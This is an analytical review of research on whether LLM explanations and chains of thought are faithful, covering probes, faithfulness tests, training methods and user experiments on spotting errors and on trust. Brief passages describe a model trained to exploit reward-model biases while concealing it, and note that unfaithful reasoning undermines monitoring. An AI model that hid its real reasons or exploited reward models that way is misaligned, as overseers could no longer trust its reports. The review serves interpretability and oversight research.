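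A probe can mislead when researchers apply it too late. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether to speak. They trained probes to read the decision from the model's hidden states, and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Before the model began reasoning, the probes scored 0.66, barely above the 0.63 scored by a classifier given only the words of the conversation. They stayed near that level through three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. The model therefore seems to have reached its decision while reasoning. However, on full conversations rather than three-line reconstructions, the probes detected a modest signal before the reasoning began.

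Mendi and Bent also probed the hidden states for the reason to speak, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. At the end of the reasoning, the reason they decoded matched the model's stated reason better than it matched the true one. By then the hidden states contained the explanation the model had written, and the probe may only have recovered the reason from that text, so the match doesn't prove that the model reports its real reasons. When they probed before the reasoning began, most of the match disappeared.

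An earlier probe does not fully settle the matter, since the model may not have formed a reason yet. A successful probe also does not show that the model used the information the probe found. To test whether the model used its reasoning, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short, which changed many decisions. Replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so disrupting the usual format caused much of the effect. After they accounted for this, the content of the reasoning still had a modest influence.

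NeuroFaith's main check avoids the problem because it reads hidden states from the question, before any explanation exists. The problem remains for the linear probe for faithfulness, which Bhan and colleagues trained on hidden states from the last token after the explanation. The probe may therefore have learned which wording goes with unfaithful explanations. Comparing it with a classifier that saw only the text, like the one Mendi and Bent used, would show how much the hidden states add.

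### Influences the explanation leaves out

NeuroFaith checks only the concepts an explanation names, so it can't penalise omissions. If a lending model refuses an applicant because of race and low income but cites only low income, its explanation scores 1. A model could score well by naming one safe concept every time. Insertion tests catch omissions, but they don't show whether the other reasons in the explanation are real.

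Researchers can also use internal methods to search for unmentioned influences, provided they know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned not to disclose this. One feature that represented these biases was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. After writing a poem, the model often added a rhyme about the task of writing it. Suppressing the features for the biases cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

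An auditor could do the same with the lending model by removing the direction for race from its hidden states, whether or not any explanation mentions race. This requires the model's weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release for their leading models. Outside researchers have therefore run these tests mostly on open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Customers who get explanations from a commercial chatbot can't run them.

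## Whether the faithfulness tests agree with one another

Tests of a model's inputs and outputs often disagree about faithfulness, which makes them harder to rely on for customers who can't open the model. Zaman and Srivastava applied several tests to the same chains of thought, and in some models more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed another test. Even a single test can give different results when the judging procedure changes, as Young found with the hint test. Young concluded that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model.

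Some of this disagreement is harmless because some tests measure causal faithfulness and others measure explanatory faithfulness. But when two tests meant to measure the same thing disagree, there is no known answer to check them against. Researchers have therefore compared the tests with expert labels, tried them on cases built to have a known answer, and trained models on one test to see whether the models' scores on others improve.

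### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and got widely differing results for the same models and data. They argue that the tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, since a model may produce its answers and its explanations by separate routes that happen to agree. For example, Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 is consistent with every sum it gets right, even if it adds the numbers another way.

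Their own measure, CC-SHAP, hides random sets of words in the question to estimate which words mattered for the answer and which mattered for the explanation, then compares the two. They say that it also measures self-consistency, but that it is a little closer to the model's workings.

The objection limits what we can conclude when an explanation passes a test, but some failures are still informative. For example, GPT-4o's answers to the bake-sale question were enough to rule out the reason it gave.

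### Asking experts to read the reasoning

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing reference labels for checking faithfulness tests. Two experts in LLM reasoning labelled 1,183 chains of thought that four models had written for questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The experts first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and dropped any case they couldn't settle. They labelled about a third of the chains unfaithful.

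The experts could not see the models' internals, so they looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Four suggest that the model chose its answer first and then argued for it, for instance by dwelling on the chosen option and neglecting the rest. The other four are breaks in the argument, such as an unexplained reversal or an irrelevant reason. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24%. A mistake alone did not count as unfaithful.

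Most automatic tests barely agreed with these labels. Shen and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, kappa averaged 0.20 for planting mistakes, 0.09 for removing steps and 0.06 for cutting the chain short. Random guesses averaged −0.06, which gives some idea of the noise. Planting mistakes worked best on algebra, where each step depends on the last, and reached 0.54 there for Llama 3.1 8B.

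An LLM judge that read the whole chain did much better, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and algebra. However, the paper's evaluation prompt repeats the annotators' definitions of unfaithfulness, so the judge was looking for the same signs in the same text. Its score mainly shows that an LLM can apply the experts' rules.

These rules probably do not detect unfaithfulness. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and concluded that it had never stood for anything. The experts called this unfaithful because the conclusion overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but it follows naturally from the etymology. A skipped step is also a poor sign of unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought that skips a step is faithful if the model skipped the same step internally.

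The experts' labels may also partly reflect the quality of the argument. They marked 52% of chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Shen and colleagues stress that this correlation is weak (0.29), but one would expect it if the experts sometimes mistook bad arguments for unfaithful ones. The experts' high agreement with each other, between 0.81 and 0.97, doesn't rule this out, because they reached it after discussing the cases.

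Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgments of faithfulness therefore still applies. Shen and colleagues reply that unfaithfulness tends to leave visible traces, and they plan to compare these traces with evidence from inside models. Until someone makes that comparison, a low kappa is as much evidence against the labels as against the test. Using an LLM as the annotator doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a step-labeling prompt that gives the LLM the correct answer, which makes errors even easier to confuse with unfaithfulness.

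### Building cases with a known answer

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) avoids human labels by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision. Suppose a lending model has to fill in a form with two entries, "adequate income" and "low debts", and should approve the loan only if both are "yes". A program can then work out which decision the form implies. If C is the rule, the paper's two scores are

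F_ID = share of cases where the decision matches C(form)

F_Strong = share of cases where it does, and the new decision also matches C(altered form)

A model could score well on the first measure by deciding directly from the application, as long as the form happened to agree with its decision. To score well on the second, its decision must also match the form after the experimenters change an entry. If 90 of 100 decisions match the original form but only 50 match both the original and the changed form, the scores are 0.9 and 0.5.

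A low F_Strong suggests that the form doesn't control the decision, though a model would also score low if it detected the false entry and sensibly relied on the application instead. F_Strong also doesn't measure how the model filled in the form, so a model could score high even if the applicant's race affected the entry for income.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases for checking the faithfulness tests themselves. They edited a model in two ways so that both versions would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one edit changes Rihanna's profession to researcher, and the other changes it to lawyer. Both versions should then answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. In the main experiment, they made the edits by adding the new fact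 to the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves.

Each test was evaluated by its diagnosticity, which is the probability that it gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. Random scoring would get 0.5. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced this measure. The table shows the results for chain-of-thought tests, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma 2 9B second.

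| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Planting mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
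| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Replacing the chain with dots averages 0.49 in these results, slightly worse than guessing, although according to the abstract it performed best overall. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test and beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of eight cases. No test beat chance by such a margin on the questions that required several linked facts.

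The test with dots scores an explanation by how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when dots replace the text. This is a weakness here because the dots are nearly the same for both explanations, so the ranking depends almost entirely on which explanation makes the model more confident. That was usually the faithful explanation with Qwen on fact-checking, but usually the unfaithful one with Gemma.

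Two other results need caution. The edits often failed on the analogy task, where the models found the supposedly faithful explanation less surprising than the other in under half of the pairs. CC-SHAP's extreme scores of 0.32 and 0.94 may therefore mean little. Zaman and Srivastava also conclude that graded scores work better than yes-or-no verdicts, which scored between 0.004 and 0.278 in a direct comparison. The paper's formula gives half a point for a tie, so a yes-or-no test that can seldom separate two explanations should score close to 0.5. The low figures suggest that ties were given nothing, in which case most of the advantage of graded scores comes from how ties were counted.

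### Training on one test and scoring on the others

If two tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should also raise its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a procedure called FaithMATE. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, one test scores them, and the model is trained either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

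Sun and colleagues used six tests: the five in the table above, which they call contextual, and the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, which they call parametric. A chain originally passed the unlearning test if it had at least one influential step. Training on the test requires a more demanding score, so Sun and colleagues also calculated the share of steps that change the answer when the model unlearns them.

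Training on a contextual test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the unlearning test raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric and recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable training target. The counts alone hardly support this, because the two rates are nearly equal and the second count leaves out one combination of model and training method that the first includes. The wide variation in gains from contextual training is better evidence. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, training on the test with dots produced about 79% of the gain in the unlearning score that came from training on the unlearning test directly, but training on early cuts produced only 23%.

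The contextual tests did not always improve together. Training on one of the four tests that alter the chain raised another of them in 96 of 144 cases, when about half would be expected if training had no effect. Training on planted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. These two tests pull in opposite directions, because a model does well on paraphrasing if its answer survives a change to the text, and well on planted mistakes if it doesn't. (*FaithCoT-Bench* also has a test called paraphrasing, but it may distort the meaning of the steps and treats an unchanged answer as a bad sign. Scores under the same name can therefore mean opposite things.)

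Combining trained models made the conflict between tests clearer. Sun and colleagues merged a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the early-cut test with one trained on the dots test. The early-cut score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the dots score from 0.15 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from its ideal of zero. The merged model may simply have become easier to sway with any text before the answer.

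An example from Sun and colleagues shows how a score can improve without the explanation necessarily becoming truer. Before training, Qwen chose a spa trip as a good strategy to improve health, but wrote that its main benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it made the same choice and wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which the question had described as good for health. The new text supports the answer better, but it is unknown whether it is closer to the reason Qwen chose the spa trip. Sun and colleagues say they did not set out to validate the tests.

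### Rewarding explanations for passing

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from rewards. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether it changed the model's answer. The reward was

r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when it changed the answer, otherwise 0

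Suppose the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", an explanation is rewarded for mentioning "secretly". If the answer stays the same, the explanation is rewarded for leaving the word out. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so always mentioning the inserted word, or never mentioning it, would earn only half the rewards.

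On random insertions, the phi-CCT score reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For hints about a user's or teacher's opinion, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for a separate experiment that trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error. The yes-or-no training alone did not make the models mention those influences in their explanations.

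The skill carried over to new datasets much better than to new kinds of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words, but training on hints did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

A model might earn many of the rewards for hints without having any access to its own reasoning. It writes the explanation after seeing its answer, so it could learn to mention the teacher whenever the answer matches the teacher's. Cheah and colleagues checked for two other shortcuts. They found no sign that the models were copying the question to be safe, but the explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name an irrelevant word, but they may also leave out context that a reader needs.

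Cheah and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in the rewards. Before training, they determined which insertions changed the model's answer, and they never updated those results. As the model changed, some insertions might no longer affect its answer, but it could still earn a reward for saying that they did.

### Models that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for LLMs, because the tests depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified:

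- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a single LLM can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same question twice.
- A model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change an LLM's answer.
- Each part of the input contributes independently, so removing it shows how much it mattered. But an LLM may still label a text as negative after every emotional word has gone.

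Better experiments can deal with much of the first two problems. Matton and colleagues asked each version of a question 50 times, and an experimenter can make harmless edits, such as removing a comma, to measure how often answers change anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity separately. The third problem is harder. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an explanation is unfaithful if it cites a word and the answer stays the same when that word is removed. But the word may still have mattered, as with "hate" in the sentence about waking up early, and more repetitions won't show whether it did.

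Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by their usefulness, which they call actionability. An LLM could, for example, put the output of a more faithful but technical method into plain language, with a fixed format and a verification step to catch invented causes. It could also set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. Researchers can test such uses without knowing what happened inside the model. But Herrewijnen and colleagues want actionability to complement faithfulness, so they still need a way to measure faithfulness.

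Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic had already published results from hint tests when it acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a post about the hint tests, it reported that unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, and it called the results discouraging for monitoring models by reading their reasoning. The finding about length might not hold on other tests, since the plain insertion test favours long explanations.

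### Ranking with imperfect tests

A test can be useful even if it misjudges some explanations. To be diagnostic, it only has to rank the more faithful explanation in a pair higher more than half the time, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness as a matter of degree. Suppose a test ranks 56% of pairs correctly, about as well as paraphrasing did on fact-checking, and its errors are independent. Given 101 pairs, it would have an almost 90% chance of ranking most of them correctly.

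A test's errors may be systematic. The test that replaces the chain with dots ranked 82% of fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma, so testing more pairs would have made the wrong conclusion about Gemma look more certain. An auditor would therefore need to try a test on the lending model itself, using cases where the reason for the decision is known. Adding a fact to the prompt, as Zaman and Srivastava did, is one way to build such cases without access to the model's weights.

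## Experiments that compare formats for finding errors

It is easier to test whether an explanation helps people find mistakes than whether it is faithful, because an experimenter can plant an error in one step and record who notices it. The results of two such experiments seem to conflict on whether structure helps. Students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment found more errors in graphs and other structured displays than in prose, but students in Lim and colleagues' experiment located errors best in a plain chain of thought.

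### The same steps in four displays

Zhou and colleagues gave 125 students at two American universities ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw only one kind of display. With no time limit, they judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. The planted errors were of nine types, including miscalculations, missing steps and wrong unit conversions.

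| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines resembling code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three newer displays did better than prose on both verdicts and location. The differences were statistically significant, though only barely for the interactive steps on verdicts (p = 0.047).

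The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. A display could therefore raise scores just by making readers more suspicious. For example, readers who called a random 75% of solutions incorrect would score 70% on average, and readers who called a random 90% incorrect would score 82%, although neither group could tell right from wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which might have tired the students. They could have balanced a set of ten by giving different students different error types.

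They also argue that the newer displays led students to rely on the model more appropriately. But each student judged only one correct solution, so there were only about 31 such judgments for each display. If the true rate of false alarms were 20%, an estimate from 31 judgments could easily be off by 14 percentage points.

Readers of the newer displays seem to have located more of the errors, and suspicion can't explain this result as easily. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who flagged every solution and guessed the step would locate only 14% to 25% of the errors.

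It is less clear which feature helped, because the newer displays also added colours, a summary and playback buttons. The interactive steps had all of these but kept the reasoning as text. They beat prose by 7.1 points in verdicts and 13.2 in location, compared with 12.1 and 19.1 for the graph, so more than half of the graph's lead may be unrelated to the graph format. The verdict scores of the three newer displays also did not differ significantly from one another.

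The paper also probably contains a copying error. It reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12, p = 0.004, for the tests of whether the four groups differ in verdicts, location and time. Three different sets of measurements would hardly produce the same statistic. The findings on verdicts and location still hold, because the comparisons of each display with prose are reported with separate statistics. The finding on time does not hold, because no two displays differed significantly and the average times were within 7 seconds of each other, while individual times had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds.

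### Colour on its own

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested one of the bundled features, colour highlighting, separately. They prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them, so that a reader sees each fact and its uses in the same colour. To test the effect on people, they took 120 of these answers, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the highlights. Because the wording was identical, this experiment isolates the effect of display better than the comparison of prose with graphs.

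Sixty-three students were randomly assigned to one of two versions. Each student judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer.

| Version | Average time | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47.3 s | 84.5% | 45.2% |
| Without highlights | 62.4 s | 78.8% | 27.8% |

Highlights made students faster and more likely to accept answers, but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 51 percentage points to 39. Students varied a lot, so the small increase in accepting right answers could be chance, but the increase in accepting wrong ones is probably real.

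Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve readers' accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Their figures support this only for fairly reliable models. If a model is right 90% of the time, readers would judge 81.5% of its answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. Accuracy would be equal if the model were right about 75% of the time, and below that, highlights would reduce it. If nine in ten answers were wrong, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the same rates would give 57.8% with highlights and 72.9% without.

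Colour alone therefore probably didn't produce the gains that Zhou and colleagues found. Their students also had to name the faulty step, which may have made them check the working. By contrast, the students who saw highlights only had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" before time ran out.

When models wrote highlight tags as part of their answers, their accuracy rose by an average of about 2.5 points on arithmetic, logic and question-answering tasks. A company could adopt the format because it improves the answers without noticing that it makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

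### Six kinds of reasoning

Lim and colleagues compared six formats that differ in what the model writes: a direct answer, the plain chain of thought, the three structured prompting methods, and self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains and takes the most common answer. GPT-5 wrote the responses in every format. Each of the fifty participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without, and looked for errors.

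The main percentages are based on small numbers of judgments. In the table, "noticed" counts everyone who saw a faulty version and did not answer "no error", while "located" counts only those who then named a particular step. The last column gives the votes for the most helpful format overall and excludes five participants who saw no difference.

| Format | Noticed an error | Located it | False alarms | Votes |
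|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |

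Lim and colleagues conclude that the plain chain of thought better supports both detecting and locating errors. The counts don't support the claim about detection. People noticed errors less often in the plain chain than in any other format, though only by one or two judgments. The plain chain and Plan-and-Solve also differed by only three false alarms. If the two formats were equally prone to false alarms, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 42% of the time.

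The difference in how often readers located the error is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce it about 0.4% of the time if the judgments were independent. But the errors themselves may have differed, because the researchers planted one separately in each version of a problem. The plain chain and Plan-and-Solve had only six faulty versions each, with about four readers per version. All nine misses for Plan-and-Solve could have come from three versions in which most readers missed the error. Of the 12 people who located an error in Plan-and-Solve, none identified its type correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain chain. This suggests that the errors planted in Plan-and-Solve were harder to recognise, regardless of any effect the format had.

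Nor do the results divide neatly into simple and structured formats. Least-to-Most is one of the structured formats, yet its readers located errors almost as well as readers of the plain chain. The direct answer has the least structure of all, and its readers did about as badly as those who saw a plan. (Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts were also the only formats with planted errors in questions about Wikipedia passages, so their figures come from a different mix of tasks.)

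Another difficulty is that participants saw the same problem six times, so someone who had already read a correct version could use it to spot the error in the next. The random order stops this from systematically favouring one format, but most chatbot users see only one explanation and have nothing to compare it with.

### What would settle the disagreement

Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different ways, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a different explanation for each format, so the formats also differed in length, wording and detail. A plan gives the reader more to check, and a faulty assumption may appear in both the plan and the working. A reader who places the error in the plan gets no credit for locating it if the experimenters altered the working.

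The layouts were also more alike than their names suggest. Lim and colleagues divided every explanation into numbered steps, including the plain chain of thought, so their best format resembled the interactive steps in the other experiment without the colours and buttons. Both results fit the idea that a simple line of reasoning is easiest to check when its steps are set apart, but neither shows that asking a model for a plan helps the reader.

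An experiment could separate the two effects by starting with solutions that contain a plan and making four versions of each:

| | Numbered steps | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| With the plan | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Plan deleted | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four versions would show the same working, with any planted error in the same calculation. Half the solutions would have no error, and nobody would see the same problem twice. None of the versions would have colours, summaries or buttons. If the display matters, people should do better with the graph whether or not there is a plan. If the extra content gets in the way, removing the plan should help in both displays. Further versions could then add colour and the other features one at a time.

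The experiment would need to be larger than the one by Lim and colleagues, which had 26 judgments of correct solutions for each version. It would need about 135 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in false alarms as large as theirs. If each person judged ten correct solutions, that would take at least 54 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

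### Longer reasoning and natural mistakes

Both experiments used short explanations with one planted error. The solutions had four to seven steps in one experiment and averaged about four in the other, whereas a reasoning trace can have more than a hundred. Structure might help more in traces that long, since nobody can hold a hundred steps in mind.

Natural mistakes can also be harder to point to. In *Graphionale* (2026), which studies graphs of LLM explanations, coders examined 60 explanations that led to wrong answers. They found false or invented content in 26 and a missing piece of critical evidence in 10. Such faults were almost absent from 120 explanations of correct answers, so a reader who spots one has good reason to reject the answer. But a graph has no node for a constraint that the model forgot. And in 10 of those 120 explanations, a claim had its own node but concerned a fine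 detail of a picture that nobody could reliably verify.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for finding errors in long reasoning traces. It splits a trace into sentences, identifies how they depend on each other, checks factual claims against web searches, and translates inferences into logic that a solver can test. The user sees suspect steps in red, with lines to the later steps that rely on them. In one session, a mathematics student examining a 97-step calculation followed the red lines back from the final answer to a faulty subtraction. The model had noted that it must borrow one from the thousands but never reduced the thousands digit.

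Sixteen people tried the tool on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but they had no plain-text group and report ratings and interviews rather than how many errors people found. The study shows that people liked the tool and that some could trace an error with it.

In a test on 13 traces, the tool's automatic warnings flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but on average only 31% of the flagged sentences were faulty. A simple prompt to GPT-5 caught 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues chose to catch more errors because a missed one forces the user to search the whole trace, while a false warning requires only a quick check. This is sensible if users do check, but the study didn't measure how often they accepted a false warning, the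 kind of mistake that Lim and colleagues counted as a false alarm.

### Turning a chart into a story

Prose can also be the clearer format. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the results of SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature of a case raised or lowered a model's prediction. These results usually appear as a chart with dozens of features. The researchers instead asked GPT-4 for a fluent story of at most eight sentences about the most important features, ending with a summary.

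In the main test of understanding, 68 people played a bank employee looking at a model's loan decisions. They answered four questions, each once with a chart and once with a story.

| Question | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
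| Would you grant the loan? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first difference is large partly because the stories ended with a summary, so readers only had to recognise it among the options. The second question is a better test because people had to predict what the model would do with a changed application, and the stories helped there too. The third difference could be due to chance. The loan applicant also changed each time a question was asked, so some of the differences may reflect easier cases.

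Better understanding didn't change how often people agreed with the model's loan decisions, which was the same for both formats. Martens and colleagues didn't check whether applicants repaid, so this agreement doesn't measure the quality of people's decisions. People took 10.6% longer with the stories.

These results are compatible with the success of graphs in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Any student knows how to follow the steps in a graph of a calculation, which also has some text underneath. But readers who have never seen a SHAP chart, which shows contributions to a score, first have to learn how to read it.

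A story can also add claims that aren't in the chart. When Martens and colleagues asked data scientists for comments, five objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, and one wrote that they were "postulating beyond the facts". The paper's own example contains such an error. GPT-4 described a rejected applicant as living "in their own house", although the record states that he rents. A reader would need the record to catch this. The comprehension questions tested whether people understood the explanation, not whether they noticed its mistakes. An auditor who wants to know why a lending model refused someone would need the numbers as well as the story.

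### Liking a format and doing well with it

The formats people preferred and the ones that helped them differ less than Lim and colleagues suggest. Plan-and-Solve beat the plain chain of thought in the overall vote by only 13 to 11, so one person switching would have produced a tie. Sixteen people said the plain chain made errors easiest to detect, and only 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. For locating errors, Least-to-Most came first with 13 votes, the plain chain had 10 and Plan-and-Solve had 5. These opinions match the measured results for locating errors fairly well. Plan-and-Solve got its votes mainly for showing how steps relate and for giving people confidence in their decisions about whether to trust the reasoning.

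In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students who used the graph scored best and were the most satisfied. But students rated the code-like display highest for engagement, and the interactive steps highest as a format they would like to study with. Each student used only one display, so none of them compared the displays directly.

Other studies show more clearly that people can prefer an explanation without performing better with it. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested Python error messages that an LLM had rewritten to be easier to read. People thought the new messages were better than the standard ones, but did not reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster. Even with a clearer message, the programmer still has to work out the repair.

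Some studies measure only what people think of a format. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested Hippo, a tool that turns a reasoning trace into a tree that users can edit. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable plain-text version to think about everyday moral dilemmas. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tree's layout at 6.00 and the text's at 3.44, and they felt more confident about their decisions after using the tree. The dilemmas had no right answers and the reasoning had no planted errors, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Seven participants reported reading the final response more cautiously with the tree, and seven reported reading it less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants trusted the response because they had already spent time on the reasoning.

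*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) examined whether people do best with the explanation format they prefer, which would be a reason to let them choose. Its 30 participants used explanations in words, maps of important features and decision trees. Most preferred words, and they did perform better with words than with feature maps. But they made fewer mistakes in a row with decision trees, which took them longer to use, and those who preferred feature maps did not do best with them. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from personal choice. Still, a designer who wants users to catch errors would learn more from planting some and counting how many they find than from asking which format they like.

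## Experiments on trust when people cannot check the answer

People who can redo a calculation can find an error planted in it, but many people consult a model because they can't do the calculation themselves. Someone who has never learned integration, for example, would have to guess whether the result is right even after reading a full page of working. For such readers, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer might be worse than no explanation. Whether experiments confirm this depends a good deal on how researchers measure trust.

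### Measuring misplaced trust

Suppose a student accepts or rejects 20 of a model's answers, half of which are wrong. She then judges another 20, also half wrong, that come with explanations.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Answers with explanations | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Three common measures give different verdicts on the explanations:

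- The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls slightly, from 5 of 11 (45%) to 7 of 16 (44%).
- The share of wrong answers accepted rises from 50% to 70%.
- Discrimination, taken as the gap between the two acceptance rates, grows from 10 percentage points to 20.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong is the student's risk each time she accepts one. It falls here because she accepts many more right answers, even though she also accepts more wrong ones. The share also depends on how often the model is right. If only one answer in ten were wrong and she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, she would accept 81 right answers and 7 wrong ones out of 100, so the share would be 8%.

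Experiments usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong answers that students accept. This share doesn't depend directly on the model's accuracy, but a student could reduce it to zero by rejecting every answer, so it means little without the acceptance rate for right answers.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure discrimination separately from the general tendency to accept advice. They use two quantities from signal detection theory:

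d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means no discrimination, and a negative c means a tendency to accept. The explanations raised the student's d′ from 0.25 to 0.76 and lowered her c from −0.13 to −0.90, making her a better judge and also much readier to say yes.

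Berger and colleagues studied cases where people had first disagreed with an AI system. Across ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Sixteen further conditions added explanations, such as highlighted words or similar examples. These showed no clear overall change in how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or in how readily they accepted its answers.

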